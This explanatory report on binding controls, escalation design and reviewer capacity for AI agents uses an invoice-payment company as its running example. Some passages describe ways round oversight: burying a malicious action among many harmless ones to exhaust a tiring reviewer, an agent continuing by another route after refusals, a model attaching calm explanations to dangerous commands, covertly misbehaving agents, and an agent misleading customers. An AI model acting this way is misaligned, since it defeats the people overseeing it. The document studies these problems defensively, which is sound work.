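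Wu and colleagues state that their specification cannot guarantee this condition. It defines how a verdict leads to a permit, but only the deployer can make sure that no payment goes out without one. A provider could therefore sell the invoice company a control that works correctly but is not binding, because payments can still go out through an old route. Finding and closing such routes is a task for the company's head of IT.

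The AI system must also be unable to change the rules. This is simple when people write the rules and store them where the system has no access, but harder when a language model helps to write them, as in some of the designs below.

The facts a binding control uses must come from somewhere other than the AI system's own account. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate recorder to capture what an agent did, and its monitor never reads the agent's description of its actions. The same caution applies to what customers tell the system. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested small checking programs, called gates, on an AI agent that handled airline bookings. In one task, a customer gave false information to obtain a cancellation that the airline's policy did not allow. The gate looked up the booking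 in the database, so the false information did not affect its check.

Finally, a broken control must block payments instead of letting them through. Reddy and colleagues let an action go ahead if one of their gates crashed, because they did not want programming faults to stop legitimate bookings. That is reasonable in an experiment, but it means their gates were not binding in the sense used here. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports the same weakness in one of its own checks. The check was supposed to prevent code changes until somebody had reproduced the fault, but it stopped enforcing anything when a program it needed was missing.

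She recommends disabling each part that a control depends on, one at a time in a safe test environment, to see whether the action still goes through. The invoice company could disconnect the supplier register from a test copy of its system and propose a payment. If the payment goes out, the control is not binding, even if it works when the register is connected.

If the control blocks by default, a fault at nine in the morning could hold up all of that day's 2,000 payments. For most of them, a delay of a few hours does little harm, while a wrong payment may be impossible to recover. But where waiting is itself dangerous, such as when releasing medicine to a hospital ward, the organisation needs a person who can take over at once.

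### Warnings, scores and instructions

Many safeguards that companies call controls do not stop a forbidden action from being carried out. The most common is an instruction in a prompt, the text that tells an AI system how to behave. Reddy and colleagues' airline agent had the full booking policy in its instructions, but the booking software carried out any correctly formatted command, including forbidden ones. When the agent ran on the cheaper of two models, 78% of its failures left the database wrong without producing an error message. A rule that exists only in the prompt can influence what the AI system proposes, but it cannot block the proposal if the system gets the rule wrong.

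An action can continue even after a warning from outside the AI system. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes mediation, which means observing an action and evaluating it against a policy, from enforcement, which means blocking, changing or reversing it. Observation is useful in itself, because a monitor that watches only the actions it might block has no record of what led up to them. But if the invoice company's software flags a payment in red and sends it anyway, the warning helps the company discover the mistake sooner without preventing it.

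A risk score, such as 0.83, is further from a decision, because somebody still has to choose what happens at 0.83. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a reviewer who gets only a number must either repeat the investigation or trust the software that produced it. The company could turn the score into a control by blocking every payment that scores above 0.8. That control would be binding but could still be poor, since the score may not measure the kind of error the company cares about. The company would also find it hard to explain to a supplier why 0.83 was too high.

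### Allowed, violation and unknown

A control with only two verdicts has trouble when the facts are incomplete. It must either refuse some legitimate actions or release some harmful ones, as *Kairos* notes. Hossain and colleagues therefore use three verdicts. For a policy P, a recorded state of affairs S and a proposed action a, their definition is, in simplified form:

- V(P, S, a) = **unknown** if the record of what led to the action is incomplete
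- V(P, S, a) = **violation** if the record is complete and the action's effect would break the policy
- V(P, S, a) = **allowed** otherwise

The verdict "unknown" describes the company's records, not the AI system's confidence. If the company has no record of a delivery, the verdict is "unknown" even if the system is 99% sure that the delivery arrived. The system may also be very unsure how to read a smudged invoice, but the verdict is not "unknown" if the invoice's figures all match the order.

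In Wu and colleagues' scheme, only valid evidence can support permission to act. Evidence can fall short because it is missing or expired, because two sources conflict, or because its status cannot be determined. The scheme has only two final verdicts, so the control denies the action in all these cases, but it records which problem it found.

A control that treated unknown as safe would be weakest when the company's records were worst. An outage at the warehouse, for example, would switch off the check on deliveries without anybody deciding to. Treating unknown as a violation avoids this danger but hides the difference between a payment that breaks a rule and one with a missing record. The first should normally stop for good, while the second may be proper once somebody finds the record. The AI system, the supplier and the staff each need to be told which has happened.

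Robodebt made the same mistake in the other direction by treating a recipient's silence as grounds for a debt. A three-valued control would have returned "unknown" and raised no debt until someone had found out what the recipient had earned.

Read literally, the definition classifies a payment as unknown if any part of the relevant record is missing, even if another part already shows that the payment breaks a rule. The money stays in the invoice company's account either way, but the company might prefer to test for clear violations first, so that its staff do not spend time finding a delivery note for a payment it must refuse anyway.

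### Three payments

Suppose the company has given its control four rules for paying an invoice:

- The account number must match the one on file for the supplier.
- The company must have ordered the goods and recorded their delivery.
- The amount must be no more than the order price.
- The company must not have paid the same invoice before.

The AI system proposes to pay $4,200 to a paper supplier. The account number matches, the order was for the same amount, the warehouse recorded the delivery, and the ledger shows no earlier payment of this invoice. The control's verdict is **allowed**, so it issues a permit for $4,200 to that account, and the bank makes the payment without anyone reviewing it.

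The AI system next proposes to pay a cleaning firm $7,900. The account, order and amount are correct, but the ledger shows that the company paid this invoice three weeks ago. The firm had sent a reminder before the payment reached it, and the AI system read the reminder as a new bill. The verdict is **violation**, and the control refuses the payment. It also has to report the refusal to the AI system. *Kairos* includes this step so that an agent does not carry on as if a blocked action had happened. Otherwise, the AI system might record a second payment that was never made.

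The third proposal is to pay $12,600 for machine parts. The account number and price match and the invoice is new, but the warehouse's software has been down since Monday, so the control cannot check whether the parts arrived. Nothing suggests a problem, but the verdict is **unknown**. The control holds the payment and refers it to the purchasing manager, with a note that the delivery record is unavailable. She can telephone the warehouse to check.

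On a good day, the clerk might have made the same three decisions as the control. With 14 seconds for each payment, she would probably have missed the duplicate, because finding it meant searching the ledger. But she might also have noticed that the company had never bought machine parts from this supplier, which none of the four rules covers.

### Who writes the rules and who signs for them

Several current designs follow roughly this sequence but take their rules from different sources. A payment rule determines which suppliers are paid and which have to wait, so who writes it matters as much as the software.

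*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that controls how AI agents use software tools such as email or banking programs. Each rule allows or forbids the use of one tool under stated conditions, for example allowing payments only to a particular account. The system applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any action that no rule covers. When it blocks an action, it can end the agent's work, ask the user what to do, or return an explanation so that the agent can try something else.

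A language model drafts Progent's rules for each task from the user's request, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This could let the AI side of the system loosen its own limits. Progent therefore compares the old rules with the new ones using a solver, a program that can work out whether one set of logical conditions implies another. If A(P) is the set of actions that the old rules allow and A(P′) the set that the new rules allow, a change takes effect automatically only when:

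A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change to the rules needs approval if it would allow anything the old rules blocked. Lowering a payment limit from $10,000 to $5,000 therefore needs no approval, while raising it to $20,000 does. In one set of experiments, only 6% of changes needed approval, so a person might have time to consider them.

But Progent also lets the user approve all expansions automatically, and Shi and colleagues used that setting in their main tests to represent a careless user. The user's only real contribution to the rules is then the original request. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that writing such rules by hand is error-prone and that the automatic updates depend on the language model's judgement. The solver's comparison answers part of the second objection, provided that somebody reads the requests to approve expansions. Organisations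 can also write fixed rules, and no drafted rule can permit what a fixed rule forbids. The invoice company's four payment rules should be fixed rules.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules with three parts: an event that triggers the rule, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to their son Bob, but may also know other people with that name. A suitable rule runs before any transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member, and requires the user to confirm if not. Users write the rules themselves or review rules drafted by a language model.

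AgentSpec's responses differ in how far they bind the agent. A rule can stop the agent, wait for the user, or carry out a prepared action such as slowing a vehicle. It can also prompt the language model to re-examine its plan, which is closer to an instruction than a refusal. AgentSpec allows any action that no rule covers, including one the rule writer forgot to consider, whereas Progent blocks it. Progent's default is safer for payments.

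The "legal interlock" comes from the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which Blycha and colleagues propose to connect each AI agent's actions to a legally responsible person or company. The interlock takes its rules from signed legal documents. The main one is a mandate that sets out what the agent may do and where doubtful cases go. The person or company responsible for the agent signs the mandate, and the agent is not a party to it. When two companies' agents deal with each other, a contract between the companies adds rules that both interlocks apply.

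A drafting tool can suggest machine-readable clauses, but only those that the parties approve take effect. A clause can accompany legal language without translating it. Blycha and colleagues imagine a duty to act "as a good agent", paired with a clause that requires the AI agent to call in five times a day for instructions on how many cinema tickets to buy. Software can check whether the agent made the calls, but a person or a court has to judge whether it behaved well, unless the parties have also appointed a person or a model to judge each act beforehand.

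The interlock can allow, deny, escalate or forward an action. Escalation sends the case to a responsible person. Forwarding sends it to a central system that may hold information the interlock lacks, such as whether a client has withdrawn an instruction, so some unknown cases can be resolved without a person. In Blycha and colleagues' example of a payment between banks, the interlock checks each payment instruction against the agent's payment limit, the client's instruction and the contract between the banks, and consults the central system if the amount is above the limit.

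| Design | Who writes the rules | Who approves them | What happens to an action outside the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A language model for each task; organisations, developers and users for fixed rules | The user, for any expansion, unless approval is automatic | The control blocks it |
| AgentSpec | Users, or a language model | The user | It goes ahead |
| Legal interlock | The responsible person or company, with the other party for shared rules | The same people, by signing a legal document | The control escalates it if it is outside the mandate, and denies it if it is outside a contract with another company |

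Only the legal interlock makes a signature part of the design. The signature would help an investigator find out who permitted a payment, but the architecture is still a proposal, and measuring its effects is left to later work. A signed contract between two banks can divide a loss between them, but it cannot take away the rights of a third person who never agreed to it. Signing forty pages of clauses without reading them is also only nominal review.

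The invoice company could adopt the signature without the rest of the architecture. The payments team could draft the rules, since its members know how invoices go wrong, and the finance director could sign each version after seeing which of last month's payments it would have stopped.

### Where controls break

Every control will sometimes allow a payment that the company should have stopped, or stop one that it should have made. For each kind of failure, the company needs a named person responsible for preventing or repairing it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends testing whether these people can do this from their own accounts, not from an administrator's. They also need the relevant information in time to act.

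**Some reasons for allowing or refusing an action cannot be written as a rule.** Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that software can decide from the current records and the details of the proposed action, which excludes policies that need legal interpretation or human judgement. Blycha and colleagues discuss an AI agent that runs a profitable online business by misleading customers about prices. The agent would comply with a spending limit and a list of approved trading partners, because neither restricts what it tells customers.

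A company could ask another AI model to judge honesty, but the control could then guarantee only that it acted on the model's judgement, not that the judgement was right. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) notes that controls for AI agents may depend on conditions that software can misjudge, which strains the traditional theory of enforcement.

The finance director is responsible for oversight here because she decides which matters to leave to rules. She could not have foreseen the flooded supplier's request, but she could have required every request for unusual terms to go to a person.

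**Steps that are each permitted can together produce a forbidden result.** In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the agent may send files, so a check on that step alone finds nothing wrong.

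To catch this, their monitor records where each file came from. It assumes that a new file inherits the history of every file the agent used to make it, even if the agent used only part of one, so that sensitive origins stay on record. The monitor also has to consider what the agent did with the material, since a legitimate total comes from the same invoice rows. *VIGIL* (2026) takes a related approach, with rules about a whole run of actions, including their order.

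The invoice company has a simpler version of the problem. Forty payments for one department may each obey the four rules but together exceed the department's annual budget. The engineer who maintains the control is responsible for making it keep running totals and histories. But the engineer cannot guess the spending limits, so each department's head has to supply one.

**Data may be missing.** When the control detects that a record is missing, it returns "unknown", and the harm is mostly delay. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, incomplete records led to more missed violations and fewer completed legitimate tasks. A gap that the control cannot detect is worse. Suppose the paper supplier agrees by email to take $600 off its bill because some of the paper was damaged, and nobody enters this in the ledger. The control allows the full payment because it finds an order, a delivery and a matching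 price, and nothing in its records shows that a discount is missing.

The task belongs to whoever keeps the record. The warehouse manager is responsible for delivery records, and the buyer who agreed the discount is responsible for entering it. They may not think of this as oversight work. When the clerk was there, she had to telephone if a delivery record was late. Now a late record stops a payment or lets a wrong one through, so the company has to tell them that the control depends on them.

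**Rules go out of date.** If the company opens a second warehouse and the control still looks only at the first one's records, it will return "unknown" for every delivery to the new building. Staff will notice that quickly, but they are less likely to notice an old rule that allows too much, such as one that exempts a trusted supplier from the delivery check when that supplier has since changed owners.

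Wu and colleagues require a new identifier whenever the content of a rule changes, because otherwise no one could tell from the log which rule the control applied. Blycha and colleagues also let authority expire. The agent's powers shrink or end if an interlock has been out of contact with the central system for longer than its documents permit. At the invoice company, the head of the payments team could take on this task, with a review date for each rule and a duty to ask purchasing and the warehouse what has changed.

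**A refusal can do harm.** One gate that Reddy and colleagues examined was meant to stop agents from charging the wrong amount for baggage. Of the 42 actions it blocked, 40 were correct. The gate applied its rule consistently, but the rule was badly written. In another task, the agent was refused repeatedly and did not find a permitted way to finish. Even when a control is right to block a bad method, the person who needs the task done may be left without a result.

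Refusing to pay an invoice can leave a small supplier unable to pay wages. Blycha and colleagues expect their interlock to include a component that learns from past human decisions and can only make the limits on an agent stricter. They want the parties to restrict how far it can tighten those limits, because blocking an act that a contract requires could put the company in breach.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a gate without exceptions can become unsafe when delay does more harm than the error the gate prevents. A binding control must bind the AI system, but a person with the right authority may still release a payment that the control has refused. The monograph recommends recording who made the exception, why, how far it extends, what evidence was available and what has to happen afterwards. The finance director should give the job of granting and recording exceptions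 to a named payments manager whom suppliers can reach by telephone. That manager should also count the refusals that turn out to be wrong, because suppliers harmed by a bad rule are often the first to know about it.

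## What happens to an escalated case

When a binding control escalates a payment, it stops the payment and leaves the decision to a person, so the invoice company still has to employ someone to do part of the clerk's old job. In the machine parts example, the control sent the case to the purchasing manager, who already has a full day's work. She can fit in one phone call to the warehouse but would not have time for dozens.

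### What an escalation must contain

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a flag without an owner, evidence and a way to resume the work is only a notification, which can go unread or leave a task suspended indefinitely. For the machine parts, a complete escalation might look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Paused action | Payment of $12,600 for one invoice, to one account |
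| Evidence | The invoice, the matching order and the supplier's account record |
| Why the control could not decide | No delivery record, because the warehouse's software has been down since Monday |
| Options | Pay, keep holding, or reject the invoice |
| Decision-maker | The purchasing manager, or her named deputy if she is away |
| Deadline | Thursday at 3 p.m., two hours before the bank's last transfer |
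| If nobody replies | The payment stays on hold, and the payments team tells the supplier why |

The monograph recommends asking a question that the decision-maker can answer in one line, such as "Did the parts arrive?", and including the system's preferred option. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own view, and suggest that reviewers record their view first. The company could follow both pieces of advice by showing the system's option only after the manager has answered.

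The reason given for an escalation should come from the control that triggered it, not from the AI system. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness (2026)*, which examines the software that connects AI models to their tools, points out that a model can attach a calm explanation to a dangerous command, and recommends showing the software's own warning first. Technical detail can also mislead people. In 31 of the 290 reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)*, users had faced approval requests that showed a command but not what it would do to their files.

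Like the control's permit, the manager's approval should cover only the payment she saw and lapse if the facts change. The control should record a refusal against the invoice itself, so that the AI system cannot split the same payment in two and propose it again. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)* had refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent continued by another route.

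### When nobody replies

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* tested five agent harnesses and found that four wait indefinitely for an answer. An organisation that sets a deadline has to choose whether the action then stays blocked, goes ahead, or is referred to somebody more senior.

Banks use both of the first two defaults. Under a service called positive pay, a business tells its bank which cheques it has issued and decides whether to pay any that don't match. According to CBNA's *What if I miss the cutoff time for Positive Pay*, the bank returns a doubtful cheque unpaid if the customer misses the cutoff. Under NBH Bank's *Reverse Positive Pay Exception Procedures* (2025), the bank instead pays any cheque the customer has not rejected by noon. NBH Bank presents every cheque for a decision, so most are presumably genuine, whereas the cheques on CBNA's list have already failed to match. Old National's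 *Small Business Check Positive Pay* lets the bank set the default separately for each business.

**Blocking** is the safer default for most payments, but it is dangerous when delay does harm. It also lets a manager refuse a payment by ignoring it, without giving a reason. The log should therefore distinguish a missed deadline from a refusal. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a program that answered "cancel" to an open request as it shut down, and that answer looked like a person's refusal.

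**Proceeding** is reasonable if the action is easy to reverse or nearly all such cases turn out to be fine. Otherwise it defeats the purpose of escalating. In *SARC*, which proposes an architecture for controlling AI agents, Besanson (2026) argues that this default makes escalation meaningless when staff are overloaded. A fraudster could also exploit it by sending invoices just before a holiday.

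**Passing the case upward** keeps a person involved, but the finance director knows less about machine parts than the purchasing manager and may receive unanswered cases from several managers at once. The purchasing manager may also learn that difficult cases go away if she waits. The chain has to end somewhere, so the last person in it still needs one of the other two defaults.

Besanson wants escalated cases decided within the "reversibility window", the time during which the action can still be undone without mounting costs, and denied if no decision arrives. In his example, an order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager. A manager with other work could easily miss that deadline, so unless one is on duty, this rule would deny many good orders. The invoice company can wait longer. It could block by default, call in the deputy halfway to the deadline, and keep a short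 list of suppliers for whom delay is serious.

### How many cases a person can decide

Suppose the control escalates 3% of the company's 2,000 daily payments, and each case takes ten minutes:

2,000 × 0.03 = 60 cases

60 × 10 minutes = 600 minutes, or 10 hours

One person can decide 48 cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves 12 undecided each day and a backlog of 60 after a five-day week. The clerk used to get through all 2,000 payments in eight hours, so the company now needs more human time than it did before it removed the reviewer. That time is better used, since doubtful payments get ten minutes instead of 14 seconds, but a company that expected to save a salary will be disappointed.

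*Queue & AI (2026)* gives the general condition for avoiding a growing backlog:

λ × m < C

Here λ is the number of tasks that arrive in a given period, m is the average human attention each one needs, and C is the attention available. m has to include the time spent repairing errors the control misses. If it misses three wrong payments a day and each takes 40 minutes to recover, the company needs another two hours of human attention a day.

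Having just enough time on average is still too little, because cases arrive unevenly. Besanson uses a standard queueing model with random arrivals. For a single decision-maker, the average wait in that model is:

W = ρ ÷ (μ − λ)

If λ cases arrive an hour and the manager can decide μ an hour, they take up a share ρ = λ ÷ μ of her time. When she can decide six an hour, the average wait is 10 minutes if she is busy half the time, 40 minutes at 80% and 90 minutes at 90%. As her load approaches 100%, the wait grows without limit. Two managers sharing the 60 cases would cut the average wait to about six minutes.

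The model doesn't cover a fault that produces hundreds of cases at once. If the warehouse's software fails on a day when half the payments need a delivery record, the control will escalate 1,000 payments, creating about 167 hours of work. These cases all raise the same question, so the warehouse manager should only have to answer it once. *When Should AI Agents Ask? (2026)* recommends letting agents withdraw questions they have since resolved themselves. Similarly, when the warehouse's records are available again, the control could retest the held payments and withdraw most of the cases.

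For other overloads, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. If a reviewer's load exceeds that maximum, the organisation has to slow the work down, pause the less important agents or add reviewers. Under the legal architecture that Blycha and colleagues propose, a large number of escalations either reduces what the agent may do or means that a second approver is required. A second approver seems a poor remedy for a shortage of reviewers' attention, although the requirement would at least slow the agent down.

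### When a case is worth escalating

The company can reduce the load by escalating fewer cases, but it needs a way to choose them. Let p be the probability that a payment is wrong, given the facts available to the control. Let W be the cost of making a wrong payment, R the cost of refusing a right one, and A the cost of the attention needed to decide. If the person always decides correctly, the expected costs are:

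- Allow the payment: p × W
- Refuse it: (1 − p) × R
- Escalate it: A

Escalating is cheapest when A is lower than both of the other costs, which means:

A/W < p < 1 − A/R

Suppose a wrong payment costs $4,000, a wrong refusal costs $200 in late fees and phone calls, and ten minutes of a manager's time costs $10. The control should then escalate any payment with between a 0.25% and a 95% chance of being wrong. Below this range it should allow the payment, and above it refuse. For a $30 invoice, where a wrong payment costs about $30, the lower limit rises to about 33%, so most small doubtful payments should go out without review. The company would still want to check a sample of them, because fraudsters may discover the limit.

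DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) show in *Act or Escalate?* that an AI system that can either act or ask should act only if its probability of being right is above 1 minus the ratio of labour cost to error cost.

The cost of attention includes delays as well as wages. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* points out that each answer holds up every other case waiting for the same person, and recommends charging each question for the attention it uses. If a long queue raises A from $10 to $50, the range for escalation narrows to between 1.25% and 75%.

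People also make mistakes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help (2026)* includes the reliability of the senior decision-maker, q, in its threshold. Applied to the choice between allowing a payment and escalating it, this changes the lower limit to:

p > A/W + (1 − q)

If the manager is right 98% of the time, the limit rises from 0.25% to 2.25%. Escalating a payment with less than a 2.25% chance of being wrong then costs more than it saves.

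These formulas are reliable only if the numbers in them are accurate. A company that counts only its own losses will set W too low for decisions about jobs or benefits, where other people bear most of the harm. The probability p should come from past cases, such as the share of payments without a delivery record that later proved wrong. The AI system's own confidence is a poor substitute. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Some were as likely to act as to ask when told that a prediction was about 54% accurate, while others still preferred to ask when told it was over 90% accurate.

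Newer models may be better at judging their own accuracy. In the same study, one model chose correctly in nearly every case after being trained to calculate the expected costs, but only when it was given the accuracy of its prediction. Without that figure, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

### Why more escalation can reduce safety

The threshold treats q as fixed, which assumes that a manager's sixtieth decision of the day is as good as her first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) instead models a reviewer who tires. In the model, each action by an AI coding agent receives a risk score from 0 to 100. Software called a guard allows actions that score below a threshold and escalates the rest.

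Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, 42 of them as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Many were deliberately hard, such as disguised destructive commands and harmless commands that look alarming. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the others. The penalty was 50 points for allowing an action that the guard should have blocked, 5 for allowing one that needed approval and 1 for escalating a safe one. With these penalties and a perfect reviewer, escalating almost everything gave the lowest penalty.

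Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one whose reliability r depends on ℓ, the number of cases reviewed so far, and on a capacity C:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 cases, but the catch rate falls to 60% by the 45th case and 30% by the 60th. It never drops below 20%. The table shows how many dangerous actions got through in the simulation.

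| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that got through at that rate | Dangerous actions that got through when the guard escalated everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety rises with the escalation rate up to a point and then falls, which Turan calls an inverted U. A guard that escalates too little lets dangerous actions through without review, but one that escalates too much uses up the reviewer's attention on harmless actions, and she approves dangerous ones later.

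An attacker can exploit this by burying a malicious action among harmless ones. When a simulated attacker used 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions. Against a guard that escalated 26% of routine actions, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

Turan says that the inverted U follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that no people took part. The reviewer in the model never recovers, even after a break. The labels are also debatable. Three language-model personas judged the same actions and agreed only moderately, with one labelling 87 of them safe and another 45. The model therefore gives the invoice company a reason to look for a limit, but the company can't use it to determine whether that limit is 25 cases a day or 100. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation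 (2026)*, which describes an earlier system for deciding when to call on a tiring expert, also relied on simulated people and assumed that every case is equally tiring.

Studies of real reviewers found a similar pattern. In the Claude Code study, testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on. Even fresh testers did far worse than Turan's fresh reviewer, who never makes a mistake. *Habituation at the Gate (2026)* followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenths of their experience, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code could explain part of the change, and getting used to the work over many reviews is different from tiring in a single day.

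*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a more direct comparison by Kale and colleagues, who tested monitors on AI agents that misbehaved covertly. When 1% of harmless cases raised a false alarm, sending people only selected cases improved detection by about 15% over blanket oversight. At that rate, the invoice company would have about 20 needless cases a day. It would make sense to put the largest and least recoverable payments first in the queue, so the manager reviews them while fresh.

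### How people lose the skill to judge exceptions

Escalating very few cases creates a different problem. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants whose designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate everything they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These include the hardest tasks, and automation has taken away the easier work that used to prepare people for them.

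Bainbridge gives several reasons why operators then do badly. Manual skills deteriorate without use. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a plant works only by acting and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a weak substitute. Operators also need to know the plant's current state, and some used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand and could rely on that experience, which their successors lacked. The invoice company might notice no problem while a former clerk handles the escalations, then struggle when it replaces her with someone who has never matched an invoice to an order.

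Escalation solves one of the problems Bainbridge describes. People cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, and a control that pauses a payment relieves them of watching. They still need to know what to do next. Bainbridge notes that frequent alarms keep an operator in practice, so a manager who decides dozens of cases a day is less likely to be out of practice than one who sees a case a month. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

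Mitchell and colleagues extend this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who rely on AI get less practice at looking for evidence and considering alternatives, so they become worse at both. They are then least prepared for rare and unfamiliar cases, where oversight matters most. The system may also get worse if its developer treats approvals as signs of success, because a tired reviewer's approvals then reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

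One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. This shows that the task is harder, but not that people cannot learn it. Much of their evidence concerns people who use AI in their own work, such as writing essays or code, rather than people whose whole job is to judge exceptions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes applying Bainbridge's argument to software agents as an analogy that nobody has measured. The argument still seems likely to hold for payments, because a manager who sees only odd invoices has little chance to learn what a normal one looks like.

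### Keeping decision-makers in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training should teach general strategies as well as set responses. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, enforced breaks, and rotation between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They cite a 1996 study on rotation, which examined how dividing tasks between people and automation affects monitoring. The study supports rotation only indirectly here, because deciding an escalated case involves more than monitoring.

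There is better evidence for making people think before they see the system's answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, with 199 participants, in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI where explanations had failed to. The experiment shows an effect at the moment of decision, but it does not show whether participants kept their skills over time. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike the extra effort.

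*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting known errors and near misses among the real approvals and measuring how many the reviewers catch. This practice may also keep reviewers engaged and build their skills. Mitchell and colleagues would respond to a missed error with a break, rotation or retraining for the reviewer. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge performance.

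Bainbridge thought that artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert was a mistake, because they would stop trusting the computer. The invoice company can reduce this risk by telling managers that some cases are tests and identifying each test after they have decided it. Managers will then know which errors were planted and can still judge the control by its real errors.

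The capacity calculation has to include the time all of this takes. With two managers, the company has 16 hours a day for about ten hours of cases. Each manager could spend half an hour checking ordinary invoices without seeing the control's verdicts and still have time for a few practice cases. A single manager, already two hours short each day, would probably drop the practice first.

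## Comparing an automated control with the human review it replaces

The invoice company can't know whether it is safer without the clerk unless it tested how many wrong payments she used to stop. This is true even if the binding control that replaces her stops nine in ten duplicate payments and she had only 14 seconds for each invoice.

Experiments on reviewers give a rough idea of what to expect. The most useful figure is the catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that people reject or correct. Overall accuracy is less useful because it depends heavily on how often the AI system was right.

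### How many errors clinicians catch

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when an accurate AI system starts to fail. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students and 30 physicians, only 11 of whom were experienced. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but had edited its advice so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction.

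The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The system's advice in the last block was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of its errors, when guessing would have caught half. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

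Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this order, and such measures reduced overreliance in Buçinca's experiment. Here the order did not help, and in the last block the participants who answered first caught 52% of the errors, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's advice first. The initial answers of those who answered first were about as good at the end as at the start, so they could still hear the difference, but they dropped some correct answers when the AI disagreed. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the system.

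The trial gives a hospital reasons both to remove the physician and to keep one. When the AI worked normally, it was right 90% of the time, but physicians using it were right only 81% of the time. When it broke down completely, it was wrong about every recording, but the physicians still got 58% of them right. A reviewer who makes results slightly worse in normal times may still be worth keeping in case the AI malfunctions, unless something else detects the malfunction. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect it than a physician under time pressure, because their software can look for shifts across many patients.

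The trial took place in a laboratory, with no patients to examine and no other tests to order. The system always got worse in the same sequence, within 40 recordings. Real faults may be subtler or come and go, which could make them harder to notice.

A working AI system produced a more favourable result in the knee study that Bauer cites. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn ligament on 200 MRI scans, once with the AI and once without. A randomly chosen half started with the AI, and everyone switched after a two-week break. Average accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it. The AI alone was right about 91% of the time, so clinicians and AI together did better than either alone.

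The AI corrected 833 wrong answers and led clinicians to abandon 132 right ones. Those 132 are the 45.5% of errors that Bauer attributes to automation bias. The percentage is high partly because the AI had removed so many of the other errors. But on the scans that the AI got wrong, clinicians' accuracy fell from 77% by themselves to 67% after seeing its answer. None of the 20 clinicians interviewed accepted that the AI had misled them.

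Warnings did not prevent this. The screen showed the AI's confidence, and the researchers had told the clinicians not to trust it when its confidence was low, yet the AI misled them most in those cases. The researchers calculated that hiding the AI's answer on 16 of the 200 scans would have prevented 42% of the misleading cases and lost only 3% of the corrections. They estimated this from the same data, without running a new test. If the estimate is right, it might be better to give a clerk no recommendation on an invoice when an AI system's confidence is low than to give one with a warning.

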